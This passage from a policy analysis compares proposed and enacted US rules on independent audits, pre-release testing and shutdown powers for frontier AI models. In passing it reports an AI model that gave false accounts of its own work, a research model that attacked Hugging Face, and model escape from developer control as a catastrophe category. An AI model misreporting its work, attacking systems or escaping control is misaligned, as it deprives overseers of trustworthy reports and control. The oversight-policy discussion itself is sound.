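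This gives cautious developers some reason to pay for an audit, but a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to order one. The scheme therefore works only if others treat a missing audit as a bad sign. Mondaq advises investors to do so, and a bank's purchasing staff could do the same.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license independent auditors, and a bill may reach legislators in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

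### California's next proposal

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed them up and convened four experts to recommend stronger ones. The experts' report came out on 18 November 2026, the same week the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report proposes that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

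This would close the largest gap in the Illinois act, because outsiders would test the models themselves, starting before release. It could also cover research models that the developer never intends to sell. The press release does not describe any requirement for the state to approve each model before launch. CalMatters explains that the shutdown power is more of an emergency measure, which would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

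The experts want the state to license auditors and to revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or lack expertise. They also ask it to consider assigning auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers in order to keep working with them. Auditors would face less of that pressure if the state assigned them.

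The report covers only catastrophic risk, so it does not address cases such as a hiring tool rejecting a job applicant because of her age. It argues that a system of credentialed auditors would later make it easier to test models for other harms. Having those institutions in place may help, but a team that tests models for hacking ability would need different skills to find age bias.

None of this is law. Legislators could start introducing bills on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", but the statement CalMatters quotes does not mention compulsory testing. Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation.

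### Three federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, would require audits and assessments that depend on the developer's size. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that refused to comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

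Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill because the bill doesn't write one testing method into law. Licensed verifiers would compete and improve their methods, but each would have to judge whether a developer had adequately mitigated catastrophic risk. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice. The risk of losing a licence could discourage lenient reports, but only if someone discovers the mistake.

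Fathom also wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. This criticism of the bill is sound, because the government could learn from an assessor that a safeguard is weak and have no power to order a repair until someone is about to exploit it.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would come closest to a licence. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it and before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

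The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend this by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. Thirty days is about 21 working days, which is roughly the suggested minimum in the evaluators' own voluntary standard and several times as long as Apollo or SecureBio got with Astra.

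Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is a fair concern for weapons, where some of the relevant knowledge is secret. But a review tied to release would not have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face. The bill also focuses on weapons and hacking, so it could miss the kind of fault that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave false accounts of its own work.

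Anthropic has drafted a bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the draft, which would apply to developers of very large models if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind the bill lists.

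The government could block a model only if it could foresee the model soon causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, the scale of harm that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

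A judge would protect developers from an arbitrary or political shutdown, a reasonable concern when one official could stop a company's main product. But the department would need strong evidence quickly, and the threshold is high. Baker Botts points out that no recently disclosed incident has caused damage on that scale. The bill covers risk as well as past damage, so a model with Astra's hacking ability and broken safeguards might still qualify, though the Hugging Face attack probably wouldn't have. Anthropic drafted these rules and would have to obey them, so legislators should treat the draft as a proposal from an interested party.

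### Voluntary federal arrangements

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. A developer can decline to take part, or release the model despite what the testers find.

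The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, is also voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release. Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate promises to host embedded evaluators are voluntary too.

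A voluntary promise can have legal consequences once a company advertises it. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's public assurances about safety, and SB 53 and the Illinois act both penalise certain false statements about catastrophic risk. If a signatory falsely claimed that an external auditor had approved its controls, a state could use the claim against the company. The company would face no such risk if it said nothing, so the pledge is most useful when companies must report publicly on whether they kept it.

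### The rules compared

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Outside review before release | Power to stop release | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 43, for lending and hiring | Law, applies from December 2027 | No | Authorities can act after sale | Authorities, on request |
| EU Article 55 with the Code of Practice | Law in force, code voluntary | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Not the evaluators; the Commission can restrict a model | AI Office, with at most a public summary |
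| California's SB 53 | Law in force | Not required | No | Public sees the developer's own summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, applies from January 2027 | Not required | No | Public sees the developer's own report |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from January 2028 | No, yearly audit of practices | No | Public and state officials, with redactions |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, in preparation | Not required | No | Depends on the audit |
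| California's November report | Proposal | Yes, at every stage | Emergency shutdown | Not stated in the press release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Audits and assessments, timing unclear from press accounts | If catastrophic risk is imminent | Not stated in press accounts |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | Yes, by the NSA | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline | NSA |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Regular reviews, not clearly before each release | Only through a federal judge | Commerce Department, for imminent risks |
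| Executive order of 2 June | Voluntary | Yes, if the developer agrees | No | Government |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Not specified | No | Not specified |

### Standards and cost

TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the audit requirement while Illinois was considering it. Its representative Ninia Linero said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, answered that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms can already perform these audits.

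An accounting firm can establish whether a safety committee met before a launch and whether staff followed up alerts, which is most of what the Illinois act requires. It would be much less able to judge whether a threshold for biological weapons makes sense. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that even specialists find it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. TechNet's objection is therefore stronger against proposals that require tests of each model than against the law it opposed.

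Cost is a weaker objection, because these laws cover only very large companies. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost less than 1% of the revenue of any developer that Illinois covers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0.

Delay could cost a developer more than the auditor's fee. A two-month wait for the NSA's review might matter a great deal if a competitor has just released a better model. But every covered developer would face the delay, and could prepare its launch during the review.

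### Whether the government could keep up

The American AI Security Act would depend on the NSA having enough specialists. *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the state laws' threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030, an average of nearly 60 new models a year. If the bill covered the same models and each team reviewed one model at a time, the NSA would need about five teams for 30-day reviews and nine or ten for 60-day reviews. Substantially modified versions would add to the workload.

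Letting a developer proceed when the agency misses its deadline protects the developer from delays caused by understaffing. But it also lets a future government end the reviews without repealing the law, by hiring too few reviewers. Congress could reduce this risk by funding the review teams through fees on developers, as Illinois does for the cost of running its act, or by limiting reviews to models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors.

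The federal government's existing testing centre also lacks a secure legal basis. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was not authorized by statute when senators reintroduced a bill to do so in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Limited government capacity is a reason to use licensed private evaluators for work that doesn't involve secrets and to reserve government specialists for weapons.

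### Federal law against state law

Trump signed an order in December 2025 that aims to override state AI laws, and Illinois passed its act despite his administration's strong opposition to such laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Congress can override a state statute, but an executive order can't do so by itself. The FRONTIER Act would set national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

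The case for one national rule is that fifty different audits would waste the time of the few people able to conduct them. So far, state laws differ little. Those in California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions, and OpenAI has published a governance framework designed to meet all three. States have also tried to avoid duplication. California must design its scheme so that auditors can reuse similar work done for other purposes.

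Illinois will let a developer comply through a federal law if state officials find that law at least substantially equivalent and it requires independent audits. Congress could therefore replace the Illinois audit with a national one without weakening the requirement. But if Congress overrode the Illinois act before 2028 and left only voluntary testing, the country's first compulsory audit requirement for frontier developers would disappear before any audit took place, much as Colorado's 2024 act did.
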